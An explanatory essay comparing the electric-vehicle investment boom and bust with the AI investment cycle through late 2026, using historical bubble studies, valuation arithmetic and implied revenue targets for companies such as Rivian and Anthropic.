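# What the electric vehicle boom and bust suggests about AI investment cycles

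## The two booms and the terms of the comparison

Electric vehicles (EVs) and artificial intelligence (AI) have each drawn a rush of investment since 2020. In the EV boom, which came first, investors bid up the shares of young companies that hoped to repeat Tesla's success, while established carmakers committed billions of dollars to electric models and battery plants. Most of the young companies later went bankrupt or lost most of their value, and the established carmakers admitted heavy losses on their EV plans in 2025 and 2026. The AI boom began in late 2022 and involves far more money. In March 2024, Fortune (2024) compared the rise of the chipmaker Nvidia with Tesla's 2020 rally and asked whether investors were paying for growth that might never arrive. That question became more pressing in the autumn of 2026, when AI shares fell sharply and some companies that build data centres had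 more trouble raising money.

### Electric vehicles, 2020 to 2026

Tesla nearly ran out of cash in 2018 and 2019. Its share price then rose sixteenfold between May 2019 and January 2021, according to *The EV Shakeout* (2025), a study by Research Affiliates, an investment firm that had warned of an EV bubble in March 2021. Investors looked for the next Tesla, and many of the candidates had nothing to sell yet.

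A company in that position struggles to list its shares through an initial public offering (IPO), the usual route, in which it sells shares to the public for the first time. Renaissance Capital, a firm that follows new listings, observed that IPO investors were reluctant to value a carmaker without revenue at more than $1 billion, and that an IPO can take a year or more to prepare. The special purpose acquisition company (SPAC) offered a way around both obstacles. A SPAC is a listed shell with no business of its own that raises cash and then looks for a private company to merge with. The merged company takes over the cash and the listing. The process can take a few months.

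Nikola, a truck start-up, was the first prominent EV company to list this way, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). Its market value reached $34 billion in June 2020, according to the research firm Morningstar. In September Hindenburg Research, a short-seller (an investor who profits when a share falls), accused the company of fraud; the truck in its promotional video had been rolling down a hill. The deals continued, and by mid-2021 companies had completed 13 mergers, which had raised $7.5 billion, with 14 more on the way, according to a count by Bloomberg's energy research arm cited in Green Car Reports. Transport Topics' *EV Startups Lose More Than $40 Billion After Taking SPAC Route Public* covered five start-ups that had listed early, including Nikola. Their combined value had reached $60 billion at their peaks, and they had lost more than two-thirds of it by May 2021.

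The largest listing came after that slump. Rivian, a maker of electric pickups, raised $11.9 billion in an ordinary IPO in November 2021, as Fortune (2021) reported. Michigan Public (2021) put its market value after the first day at close to $100 billion, more than that of Ford or General Motors, though it had built only a couple of hundred vehicles. Rivian is a pure-play company, meaning its fortunes depend almost wholly on a single technology. By late 2024 its value had fallen to $13.6 billion, according to Research Affiliates. Among other pure-play companies, Lordstown Motors and Proterra failed in 2023, and Canoo was bankrupt by 2025.

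The established carmakers' losses came later and show up instead in their accounts. Capital expenditure is money that a company spends on long-lasting assets such as factories, data centres and chips. A write-down is an accounting charge that a company takes when an asset is worth less than the value recorded in its books. Suppose a carmaker spends $1 billion on a plant for an electric truck, cancels the truck, and finds that the plant is worth $300 million for anything else. It takes a charge of $700 million, although it spent the cash when it built the plant. The date of a write-down therefore shows when a company admitted a mistake, which may be years after it made the mistake.

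Carmakers' announcements often mix write-downs with new costs. On 6 February 2026, Stellantis, the owner of Jeep and Fiat, announced charges of €22.2 billion, which its chief executive blamed on "over-estimating the pace of the energy transition" (Claims Journal, 2026). Axios' *Stellantis' $26 billion write-down adds to a mountain of EV losses* reports that the company will pay $7.7 billion of the total in cash over four years. Together, the charges at Stellantis, Ford, General Motors and Volkswagen exceeded $50 billion.

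### AI, 2022 to 2026

The AI boom has a clearer starting date, November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. People and firms took up such tools faster than earlier waves of computing, as EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) recounts. Investment in models, chips and above all data centres followed.

Much of the money passes through three types of company. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Hyperscalers are the few very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that build data centres partly from their own profits. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer companies that rent out AI chips and pay for them mostly with borrowed money. The labels overlap, since Google also develops frontier models. How these companies are funded matters much more than what they do. Anthropic and CoreWeave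 are pure-play AI companies, just as Rivian is a pure-play electric vehicle company, while Amazon could lose heavily on AI and still have income from its retail business.

By the autumn of 2025 these companies were signing contracts with one another on a scale that alarmed some observers. In Tech Brew's *What history tells us about an AI bubble*, Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology and society, pointed to a $300 billion cloud deal between OpenAI and the software company Oracle. The article also described an agreement between OpenAI and Nvidia as somewhat circular. All three historians Tech Brew consulted thought that AI was in a bubble.

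The stock market turned decisively only a year later. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology shares, set a record on 6 October 2026. On 30 October it fell by more than 3.5%, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026), relaying a BBC report. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections then raised fears of limits on data centres, and on 5 November the S&P 500, a broader index, lost 4.4%, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). By then the Nasdaq was in a correction, a fall of 10% from a recent peak.

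The losses were very uneven. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (Reuters, 2026) reports that CoreWeave fell 12% that day and Nebius 15%, while Amazon fell 2.5% and Google's parent, Alphabet, fell 2%. The two neoclouds had lost at least half their value since 6 October. Reuters traced the worry about their financing to a rise in US interest rates in late summer, well before the election.

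On 19 November, two weeks after the sell-off, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest IPO in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares sold at $83 and closed the first day at $97.17, which gave the company a market value of about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports that they were below $83 five days later. Nvidia's shares fell another 7% on 4 December, and EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026) linked the fall to doubts that AI sales could cover the cost of the infrastructure.

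### Three meanings of "bust"

People who say that a boom has gone bust may mean that share prices have fallen, that investment has fallen, or that people have stopped using the technology. These are separate events. EconoFact distinguishes a financial bubble, in which asset prices run far above underlying value, from overbuilding, in which companies build more capacity than anyone currently needs. It adds that the two typically occur together. Neither determines whether people keep using the technology. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies technology bubbles, gave Tech Brew the example of Britain's railway mania in the 1840s, when investors lost heavily, "but traffic kept growing".

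Electric vehicles followed the railway pattern. Start-ups' share prices collapsed from 2021, and Western carmakers cut back their electric investment several years later, but use kept rising throughout. The International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), whose figures include plug-in hybrids, reports that more than 20 million electric cars were sold in 2025, a quarter of all new cars. Annual sales had grown by about 3.5 million in each of the five years from 2021, a period that includes the whole share-price collapse.

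Growth slowed in 2026. Sales in the first quarter were 8% below the year before, and a rebound in the second quarter almost made up the loss, according to the IEA's *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026). The consultancy Benchmark Mineral Intelligence counted 17.5 million sales from January to October, up 5%, according to AsiaOne's *Global electric vehicle sales return to growth in October* (2026). Even if sales were much weaker, the number of electric cars on the road would keep rising for years, because only about 5% of the world's cars are electric and most of those are fairly new.

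A US federal tax credit for EV buyers ended after September 2025, and sales dropped. *Global EV Sales Hit 2.15 Million in September 2026* (Krivevski, 2026) reported that North American sales that month were 44% lower than a year earlier, while Europe set a record. In October, North American sales were 24% higher than a year earlier. Demand had hardly changed since September, but the year-on-year figure rose because October 2025 was the first month without the credit. Benchmark's data manager, Charles Lester, judged that the US market had settled at a lower level and had not recovered. So an American investor and a European investor could disagree about whether EV demand went bust and each be right about their own market.

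Growing use also does not mean that the companies that paid for the boom will benefit. Chinese carmakers supplied 60% of the electric cars sold in 2025. By the IEA's figures, companies that mainly make petrol and diesel cars still have about 98% of petrol and diesel sales, but only around 55% of electric sales.

For AI, the three questions need separate answers. Share prices have fallen, and the economist John Higgins told Fortune (2026) in March 2026 that technology shares had become cheaper relative to profits than at any time since the pandemic. On valuation alone, he said, one could argue that the bubble had already burst. However, a price-to-earnings ratio can also shrink because earnings grow, with no loss to shareholders. As for investment, a company able to raise $81.3 billion a fortnight after a market rout still has willing buyers. A funding contraction, meaning a sustained fall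 in the equity and debt available to AI companies, would matter most for AI developers, and it can happen with or without a crash in share prices.

### What one past case can teach

A single case can show how a mechanism works. In the SPAC boom, for instance, companies without products came to be worth billions because a new kind of listing let them sell shares to less demanding buyers than usual, and early gains brought in more companies and buyers.

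One case can also refute a general claim. EVs spread even though shares in many EV companies collapsed, which refutes both the claim that investors do well whenever a new technology spreads and the claim that a technology must have failed if its shares collapse.

The EV comparison cannot show how likely an AI bust is. The EV boom is a single case, and people cite it because it ended badly, so even several more cases chosen that way would be a poor guide to how often booms end in busts. Research Affiliates asks whether AI is the next such delusion and answers "Probably". It bases that judgement on railways, early carmakers, airlines and the dot-com years as well as EVs, so the judgement's reliability depends on how complete that list is. EconoFact also reasons from past booms but acknowledges that "each cycle is different".

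Each lesson from EVs carries over to AI only if the same mechanism is at work in both industries. The SPAC mechanism mostly doesn't apply to AI. Anthropic went public through an ordinary IPO, with a product in wide use. Government policy is a partial match because it affects both industries, but in different ways. In the United States, the tax credit supported demand for EVs, and sales dropped when it ended. The political threat to AI in late 2026 was to supply. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected in 2028 at risk, according to Reuters. A shortage of permits could make existing data centres more valuable, whereas the end of the subsidy left EV plants with too few customers.

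### The evidence and the outcomes at stake

Several kinds of evidence help with these checks, though each has limitations. Economists' models and large samples of past booms can show how often outcomes occur, which one case can't show, but they group very different industries together. Share prices reflect changes in expectations within hours but reveal little about how much a technology is used. Company accounts are more reliable but arrive late, as the carmakers' write-downs did. Lending records show who can still borrow and on what terms, which largely determines whether a neocloud can keep building. Case histories of companies that ran short of money show what managers cut first. Studies of what happens to research when money is tight also help, but many concern other fields, so, like the EV case, they are relevant only where the same mechanism applies to AI.

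For AI, three outcomes depend on the answers. The first is consolidation, or how many frontier labs would be left after a funding contraction and who would own them. The second is safety work. The labs' safety teams, which study, test for or reduce the dangers of the models, draw on the same budgets as everything else. The third is pace, or how fast the most capable models improve. One of these could change without the others. A contraction might close several labs but barely slow the survivors, which would still have their installed compute, the AI chips already bought and running, and might buy a failed rival's chips cheaply.

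## How often technology booms end in busts, and why

### Counting the busts

William Gildea, who writes about AI investment, reviewed nearly 800 technologies from the past three centuries and found about 200 booms that needed physical construction, as the AI boom needs data centres. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports that three in four of those booms ended in a bust. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. Examples include British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s.

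The 58% applies only to the booms that went bust, which were about 150 of the 200. Warren and Gildea give no figure for the other 50, so a reader cannot calculate an expected loss from the two numbers. They also do not say how far prices had to rise to count as a boom or fall to count as a bust.

The price of Bell telephone shares in the 1880s shows how much can depend on those thresholds. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, the management scholars Goldfarb and Kirsch reconstructed it from old Boston newspapers. A share cost $145 in October 1881, $296 in March 1883 and $150 by the summer of 1884. That 49% fall counts as a bust if the threshold is 40%, but not if it is 50%. By 1889 the shares were back above $200. The threshold also affects the median fall, because a researcher who counts only falls of half or more will never find a median below 50%.

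Hindsight probably makes the record look worse than it was. Warren and Gildea do not explain how Gildea chose his technologies, and people may remember a rapid rise that never reversed as ordinary growth. If so, the three-in-four figure is too high. Measuring losses from the peak also exaggerates them, because nobody recognizes the peak until it has passed and few people buy all their shares there. The Nasdaq fell 77% between March 2000 and September 2002, but by Goldfarb and Kirsch's figures it was still 18% higher than on the day in August 1995 when the browser company Netscape went public and drew investors' attention to the internet.

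Many of the 200 booms also shared a stock market, so they are not fully independent. Dot-com and telecoms shares crashed together after 2000, and radio and aviation shares both attracted buyers in the bull market of the late 1920s. With 200 independent booms, the sampling error on a rate of 75% would be about six percentage points either way. With only 30 separate episodes (a guess, for illustration), it would be about 15 points. Even at the bottom of that wider range, about 60% of such booms ended badly.

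Warren and Gildea name two traits that AI shares with past busts: investors can buy shares in pure-play companies, and outside money, much of it debt, pays for construction. In the past busts, companies also built capacity before they had paying customers for it. AI companies have not yet done this, since Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue more than covers the yearly cost of the data centres in service. The EV start-ups of 2021 had pure-play shares, outside money and hardly any customers, so they resemble the past busts more closely than AI does.

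However, such a list is weaker evidence than it seems. Goldfarb and Kirsch use racehorses as an example. Knowing that every champion ate more oats than vegetables does not help a breeder if the horses that finished last did too. Similarly, outside money is a warning sign only if the booms that avoided a bust had less of it, and Warren and Gildea do not make that comparison.

### Four conditions for a bubble

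Goldfarb and Kirsch built their own sample so that they could compare winners with losers. They took major innovations from economists' studies of long waves of growth, whether or not speculation had followed. They derived their conditions from 58 innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, then tested them on 30 more recent ones, including the internet, keyhole surgery and liquid crystal displays. Their own list covers only the first 58, while the figure of 88 in publicity for their book includes both groups.

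They found four conditions that make a bubble more likely. A boom can meet all four and never crash.

Uncertainty here means doubt about how anyone will make money from a technology and which companies will. In the early 1920s nobody knew whether the profits from radio would come from broadcasting, receivers or transmission equipment. Investors could bet on each of these, and their competing bets pushed up share prices across the sector. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America, which made receivers and also broadcast, rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 by 1932. Bell's patents reduced the uncertainty about the telephone, because rival inventors had little to offer investors once the US Supreme Court had upheld the patents.

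The second condition is that the public can buy shares in pure-play companies. When a diversified company develops a technology in-house, speculators have nothing to buy that closely follows the technology's fortunes.

The third is a shared story, often one that a single event makes widely known. After Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight across the Atlantic, 127 airline and aircraft companies sold shares to the public. The story of Bakelite, the first synthetic plastic, was less exciting. Even when investors are right that a market will be huge, they can make the mistake of pricing every company in it as a winner, an error known as the big market delusion.

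The fourth condition is novice investors, which Goldfarb and Kirsch illustrate by comparing Cleveland and London, two cities that adopted the same invention. In April 1879 Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland with twelve electric arc lamps. Wealthy local businessmen who knew him funded his company, and most of them kept their shares. Perhaps forty dubious lighting ventures also sought money in Cleveland, but they seem to have raised little. In London, shares in the British company that used Brush's system traded on an exchange that charged low commissions, listed small companies and let buyers wait up to two weeks before paying. British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882. In mid-May the main Brush company lost £600,000 of its market value in three days. SPACs later gave novice investors roughly the same kind of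 access to EV start-ups as the London exchange had given them to electric lighting companies.

After the crash in London, Parliament passed a restrictive law with the support of gas companies. Goldfarb and Kirsch blame the law for leaving London dark well into the 1890s, when Paris and New York had electric light. A bust can therefore hold back a technology if it changes the politics around it, unlike in the railway pattern, where investors lose money but use of the technology keeps growing.

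Goldfarb and Kirsch call any large rise and fall in prices a "boom and bust episode". They call it a bubble only if many novices were investing at the time and a recognisable story went with it. Two of their four conditions are therefore part of the definition, so it is no surprise that bubbles meet them. The conditions are more useful if they also predict boom and bust episodes in general.

Their book came out in 2019, before either boom, so they could not have fitted the conditions to EVs or AI. The scores below apply those conditions to both.

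| Condition | Electric vehicles, 2021 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Medium. Everyone knew how a carmaker earns money, but not which new carmakers would. | High. The profits could go to chipmakers, cloud companies, frontier labs or the businesses that use their models. |
| Pure-play companies | High. Thirteen companies had completed SPAC mergers by the middle of the year. | High. CoreWeave, Nebius and, since November, Anthropic have listed shares, though hyperscalers pay for much of the construction. |
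| Shared story | High. Investors were looking for the next Tesla. | High, but disputed. ChatGPT's release drew everyone's attention to AI; by late 2026 talk of a bubble was also common. |
| Novice investors | Probably high. SPACs reached less demanding buyers, and cars are a familiar product. | Medium. Chatbots are just as familiar, but profitable companies and professional lenders supply much of the money. |

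EVs did go bust, which counts as one success for the framework. AI scores about as high as EVs overall, but higher on uncertainty and lower on novice investors. The evidence on novice investors is the weakest, because how EV companies sold their shares only indirectly shows who bought them.

The score for AI could also be too low. Goldfarb and Kirsch count experienced investors as novices if they are new to a type of asset and overestimate how much it resembles the ones they know. A property lender who treats a data centre full of AI chips like an office block with a reliable tenant would be a novice by this definition. If many of AI's lenders reason that way, AI should get the same score as EVs.

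### Busts without foolish investors

The financial economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi deny that a crash shows that investors were foolish. In a 2006 paper, they asked whether there had been a Nasdaq bubble in the late 1990s and argued that uncertainty about a company's future growth can justify a very high share price, even if the price later collapses.

Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a company will pay a dividend of $1 a share next year, and investors require a return of 10% a year, known as the discount rate. If the dividend grows at a steady rate forever, the share is worth next year's dividend divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. If growth is certain to be 5%, the share is worth $1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $20.

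Now suppose that growth is equally likely to be 2% or 8%. Average growth is still 5%, but the share is worth $12.50 if growth is 2% and $50 if it is 8%, so a sensible investor would pay the average, $31.25. That is more than 50% higher than the price when growth was certain to be 5%, because high growth adds far more value than low growth takes away.

When investors learn the actual growth rate, the price jumps to $50 or drops to $12.50. The 60% drop is almost exactly the size of Gildea's median bust, even though nobody in the example made a mistake.

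With even odds, only half of such booms would end in a drop. But a small change to the example also produces Gildea's frequency. If there is a one-in-four chance that growth is 8.8% and a three-in-four chance that it is 2%, the share is worth about $30. It then falls by 59% three times in four and rises to about $83 one time in four.

Gildea's two headline figures therefore don't show whether investors were foolish or were sensibly taking long shots. The gains in the booms that did not go bust would help to show which. If investors were sensible, a few very large gains should have made up for all the losses; otherwise, investors as a group should have earned less than the return they required.

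In 2009 Pástor and Veronesi added another reason for prices to fall, which applies when a technology succeeds. At first a new technology is a small part of the economy. If it fails, its shareholders lose money, but their jobs and other investments are safe, so they do not ask for much extra return. As more of the economy adopts the technology, its failure would hurt wages, profits and share prices everywhere, and investors can no longer protect themselves by holding other shares. They therefore demand a higher return, which means a higher discount rate. If the discount rate in the example rises from 10% to 12%, and the odds of 2% or 8% growth stay even, the share's value falls 44%, from $31.25 to $17.50, without any bad news about growth.

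This explanation suits AI better than EVs. 中财网's *德银警示：AI股票三大信号已亮红灯 回调风险逼近* (2026), a Chinese news report on a Deutsche Bank study, puts AI-related shares at about 30% of the market value of the hundred largest US companies, so an investor who holds the whole American market cannot avoid exposure to AI. The American economy could have lost the five early EV start-ups' entire peak value of $60 billion without much harm. Their collapse looks more like the drop from $31.25 to $12.50, as investors learned how far the companies were from making and selling vehicles.

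Goldfarb and Kirsch raise two objections to accounts like this. First, anybody can justify almost any price by imagining the right future. Second, models of rational investors do not explain why booms and busts should be more likely when novices are buying. The second objection is harder to answer, but Goldfarb and Kirsch also note that rising markets attract novices, so the novices may be partly a result of the boom.

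A regulator has reason to care whether investors were foolish or made reasonable bets that failed. Rules that protect investors might prevent the next bubble if they were foolish, but there is little to fix if their bets were reasonable. The distinction makes little difference to an AI company that needs to raise money, because its shares become harder to sell in both cases.

### Why companies build too much

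A theory of share prices does not explain why companies lay more track or cable than anyone needs. In the nineteenth century, American railway companies borrowed heavily to build new lines. According to EconoFact, they eventually offered more bonds than investors wanted to buy, and many went bankrupt once they ran out of lenders. The bankruptcies brought down a large bank, and the financial panic of 1873 followed.

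During the fibre-optic boom of the 1990s, companies spent more than $500 billion on laying fibre, according to a commentary on the investment firm site ipcc.ca (2025). Internet traffic grew quickly, but capacity grew faster. Bandwidth prices then fell sharply, according to the asset manager Purpose Investments, and companies that had borrowed to build were left with debts they could not support. The cables survived, and new owners bought them cheaply.

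Society may gain from a technology boom and bust even when investors lose money. Morck (2021) argues in *Kindleberger Cycles* that companies spend too little on research because most of the benefit goes to others, and that a mania for a new technology may partly correct this by flooding it with money. AI hardware will leave less of lasting use than railways did, though. Purpose Investments notes that railways lasted for decades, while AI chips go out of date within a few product cycles. Anyone who buys a failed company's chips has to use them soon.

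Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, turn overbuilding into a mathematical model. An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it collapse, as happened in the 1980s. Their model follows ten technologies. Each has links to about five others, and each has its own supply, demand, investment and market capacity, which is the most demand that the market can support. Four equations describe how these change over time:

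- change in supply = *b* × investment − *d* × supply
- change in demand = *r* × demand × (1 − demand ÷ capacity) − *α* × supply × demand
- change in investment = *α* × supply × demand − *c* × investment
- change in capacity = *σ* × (demand for linked technologies − demand for this one), or zero if that is negative

Investment creates supply, and old supply wears out. Demand grows towards the market's capacity, but sales use up demand. Sales also attract new investment, and *α* sets how strongly. The market's capacity never shrinks, and it grows when linked technologies are in greater demand, at a speed that depends on the diffusion rate, *σ*.

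A delay between investment and supply produces the overshoot. Strong sales attract investment, which keeps adding to supply for some time afterwards. By then buyers have what they want, so demand and sales drop. Investment dries up and supply shrinks until demand recovers and the cycle starts again. In a single market with a fixed capacity of 100, the swings die out if *α* is below about 0.005 and continue indefinitely if it is higher.

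Links between technologies make the market less stable. With *α* at 0.001, well below the single-market threshold, the ten technologies settle down when *σ* is 0.001. When *σ* is 0.005, they go through irregular booms and busts, which tend to get larger. A likely reason is that the single-market threshold is inversely proportional to capacity, so a market with five times the capacity has a threshold one-fifth as high. As demand for related technologies expands a market, a response to sales that was once too weak to cause a cycle becomes strong enough to do so. Networks in which a few technologies have most of the links become unstable sooner, because a boom in one of those technologies spreads to all the others linked to it.

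How far this applies to AI is doubtful. Roman and Bertolotti chose the values of *b*, *r*, *α* and the other parameters to illustrate typical behaviour, and say they did not calibrate them to real systems. Their main comparison for booms and busts uses 6.1 million sales of non-fungible tokens (NFTs), digital certificates of ownership, between 2017 and 2021. The simulated curves look like the NFT data in that both show large, irregular peaks and collapses, but many other models could produce similar curves. They also do not fit any of their equations to spending on AI.

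The model's assumptions also leave out much of what happened to EVs. It assumes that investment follows sales, but many EV start-ups raised money before they had sold anything. AI companies have sales, so the model suits them somewhat better. But it leaves out share prices, companies that could go bankrupt, and debt, which brought down the railways. When the model becomes chaotic, demand for the technologies eventually falls to zero. That may describe NFTs fairly well, but sales of electric cars kept growing while investors lost money.

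Roman and Bertolotti recommend open standards and more knowledge sharing, partly because these would strengthen diffusion. Yet in their full model, faster diffusion is one of the two things that cause busts. They address this by arguing that open standards would also spread the network's links more evenly, which makes a network more stable. Nobody has measured the numbers that determine which effect would be larger in AI.

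### Putting a date on a bust

The diffusion model cannot predict when an AI winter would begin. Roman and Bertolotti ran it twice with starting levels of demand that differed by only 0.01, and the results soon diverged. Nobody can measure demand for AI anywhere near that precisely. Roman and Bertolotti conclude that a new AI winter is plausible, but they do not predict its timing or severity.

Analysts at Deutsche Bank studied 19 widely used technologies from the past 200 years, including railways, electricity and semiconductors, and looked for warning signs that had preceded crashes. Werther (2026) reports in *Achtung* that AI shares now show three of the five market signals the analysts examined: a very strong rise (the leading AI shares had doubled in two years), high valuations and a growing concentration of the market in a few companies. In the past, a steep fall became more likely as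 more signals appeared, but the analysts did not think that history pointed to an immediate fall.

They also found that shares in information technologies of this kind usually peak, relative to the rest of the market, about 5.4 years after launch. ChatGPT is four years old, as 中财网 notes, and a peak 5.4 years after its release would fall in the spring of 2028. But that date rests on few cases, since only some of the 19 technologies were information technologies, and it depends on which event counts as the launch. For the internet, the Nasdaq peaked less than five years after Netscape's listing in 1995 but almost nine years after the first public website in 1991, and either event could count as the launch.

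The analysts also looked for outside shocks. On 1 December 2026 they saw no recession or funding squeeze, and AI companies had not begun to fail in large numbers. But a funding squeeze can arrive quickly, and worries about the neoclouds' financing had already helped to halve their share prices that autumn.

The market signals would have been of little use for EVs, because the start-ups crashed even though they were too small to make the stock market noticeably more concentrated. Even investors who recognised the EV bubble could not time its end. Research Affiliates warned of a bubble eight months before Rivian's listing, the largest of the boom.

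## What investors paid for in electric cars and in AI

Research Affiliates' 2021 warning applied an idea from Cornell and Damodaran's *The Big Market Delusion* (2020). The two finance professors argued that investors in a promising new market overprice its companies as a group, even if a few later prove to be worth the price. When investors price each competitor as the eventual winner, the companies' combined price exceeds what the market can support, because they cannot all win the same customers.

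Damodaran (2019), in *The Market is Huge! Revisiting the Big Market Delusion*, traced the error partly to the people such markets attract, founders who are sure they will win and venture capitalists who are sure they can pick the winners. Investors then compare the young companies by number of users or sales growth, without having to work out how large a share of the market each company needs. In October 2018, for example, investors valued the top ten cannabis companies at more than $48 billion, over 20 times their combined revenue. Within about a year, cannabis shares had lost more than half their value. Damodaran also listed AI among the big markets, three years before ChatGPT's release.

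### From a share price to a revenue target

The missing calculation is short. Suppose investors pay V for a company and want a return of r a year. If the company pays no dividends and issues no new shares, it has to be worth V(1 + r)^T after T years. By then it has presumably matured, and its shares sell for some ordinary multiple, M, of its yearly profit. Profit is the margin, m, times yearly revenue, R. So m × M × R has to equal V(1 + r)^T, and the revenue that today's price implies is:

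R = V(1 + r)^T / (mM)

Rivian was worth roughly $100 billion after its first day of trading. To earn investors 10% a year from that price, it would have to be worth $259 billion after ten years. If its shares then sold for 12 times annual profit, it would need a profit of about $22 billion, which at a 6% margin would require revenue of about $360 billion a year. That is about the revenue of Volkswagen, one of the two largest carmakers in the world.

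An AI lab that investors value at $1.5 trillion would have to be worth $3.9 trillion after the same ten years. Software companies tend to have higher margins than carmakers, and their shares tend to sell for higher multiples of earnings. With a margin of 25% and a multiple of 25, the lab would need revenue of about $620 billion a year.

These inputs are guesses, and the answer moves a lot when they change:

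| Assumptions | Revenue Rivian would need | Revenue the AI lab would need |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $360 billion | $620 billion |
| Higher margin (10% for Rivian, 35% for the lab) | $216 billion | $445 billion |
| Higher margin and higher multiple (20 for Rivian, 30 for the lab) | $130 billion | $370 billion |
| Lower margin (4% for Rivian, 15% for the lab) | $540 billion | $1,040 billion |
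| Required return of 15% a year | $560 billion | $970 billion |
| Lower margin and required return of 15% | $840 billion | $1,620 billion |

Rivian's price looks too high in every row. Even the lowest target, $130 billion, was close to Ford's revenue at the time, and Rivian had barely begun building vehicles.

The lab's price is harder to judge. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $68 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Revenue would have to grow about 25% a year to reach $620 billion in ten years, and it grew by more than that in the third quarter alone.

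The margin is more doubtful than the growth. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay, fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third. If it stayed at 15%, the target would rise above $1 trillion. Nolan also reports that lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. That is small next to $17 billion, but investors in a big market tend to overlook this sort of competition.

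New shares would raise the target further. If a company increases its share count by a fifth over the ten years, its revenue has to be a fifth higher to give today's buyers the same return.

### Whether the market is big enough

A single company's target can be demanding without being absurd. The test for a big market delusion is to add up all the competitors' targets and compare the total with the size of the market.

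Damodaran did a fuller version of this calculation for online advertising in August 2015. He fixed the required return, the margin and the capital needed for each extra dollar of sales, then raised each company's growth rate until it justified the share price. Facebook needed revenue of $129 billion in 2025. The listed companies together needed $523 billion, but he expected the whole online advertising market to reach only $466 billion, even on optimistic assumptions. He concluded that investors were overpricing the group.

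He had underestimated the market. Google, Meta and Amazon alone reported selling more than $466 billion of advertising in 2024, and Meta, Facebook's parent, passed its $129 billion target in 2023. The test is only as accurate as the forecast of the market's size, which is the hardest number to get right for a new technology.

That number was fairly easy to estimate for electric cars, because people were already buying cars and a new kind of motor was unlikely to make them buy many more. Arnott, Cornell and Wu (2021), in *Big Market Delusion*, the original Research Affiliates warning, found that eight electric specialists had a combined market value of $1.0 trillion at the end of January 2021. The traditional carmakers in the sample were worth $1.1 trillion and had about 42 times the specialists' revenue. On the assumptions used above for Rivian, the eight specialists would have needed combined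 revenue of $3.6 trillion a year, more than the roughly $2 trillion to $3 trillion that all the world's carmakers took in. On the most generous assumptions in the table, they would have needed $1.3 trillion, still around half of the industry's sales.

Arnott and his co-authors also noticed that Tesla's price made sense only if Tesla was going to dominate the car industry, in which case its rivals should have lost value. But all eight specialist electric carmakers had more than doubled in value in a year.

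The same calculation for AI starts with Anthropic at $1.5 trillion and OpenAI, which investors last valued at $852 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Under the starting assumptions, the two labs would need about $980 billion a year in revenue between them. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) quotes the technology analyst Ben Bajarin as putting business spending on software outside China at almost $1.5 trillion a year. The two labs would need about two-thirds of that. If software spending grew by 10% a year for a decade, they would need only a quarter, or about 40% if their margins were 15%. Google, Meta, the Chinese labs and thousands of software companies would be competing for the same budgets.

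However, software may be the wrong market for this comparison. OpenAI also sells to consumers, and the labs hope to sell work that people now do for pay. World output is above $110 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to workers, so $980 billion would be less than 2% of the world's pay. The labs' prices look stretched against software budgets but modest against wages. Damodaran would distrust the larger market. He complained that young companies justify their prices by claiming enormous markets, as Uber did when it put its own at more than $6 trillion. But nobody yet knows how much paid work AI will take over, so the comparison cannot show that the labs are overpriced, as it did for the electric specialists.

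### How the electric specialists turned out

In January 2021, investors were paying an average of 145 times yearly sales for electric vehicle specialists and 1.20 times for traditional carmakers, according to Research Affiliates' 2025 study. The study cites Scott McNealy, who ran the computer maker Sun Microsystems during the dot-com boom. He said that at ten times sales, Sun could have paid investors back in ten years only by giving them all its revenue, leaving nothing for parts, staff, research or taxes.

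The average of 145 overstates how expensive a typical specialist was, because Electra Meccanica, a small maker of three-wheelers, had a ratio of 600. If the average covers the seven specialists other than Nikola, the six without Electra Meccanica averaged about 70, still nearly 60 times the figure for traditional carmakers. The average already excludes Nikola, which had almost no sales. The 2025 study gives Nikola's ratio as over 2,200 and the 2021 article as 22,000, so at least one figure is wrong.

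Research Affiliates started with the world's 40 largest listed carmakers, dropped three that disclosed too little, and later added nine newcomers, including Rivian and Lucid. It followed the shares of these 46 companies, 11 of them electric specialists, from 2021 to 2024. An investment of $100 in the companies with the highest price-to-sales ratios, all of them electric specialists except Ferrari, shrank to $53 on average. The same investment in the companies with the lowest ratios, mostly traditional carmakers, grew to $113. The S&P 500 gained 66%, largely because of AI. An investor who had spread money equally across the specialists in the 2021 article ended up with nearly 80% less money than one who had bought the index.

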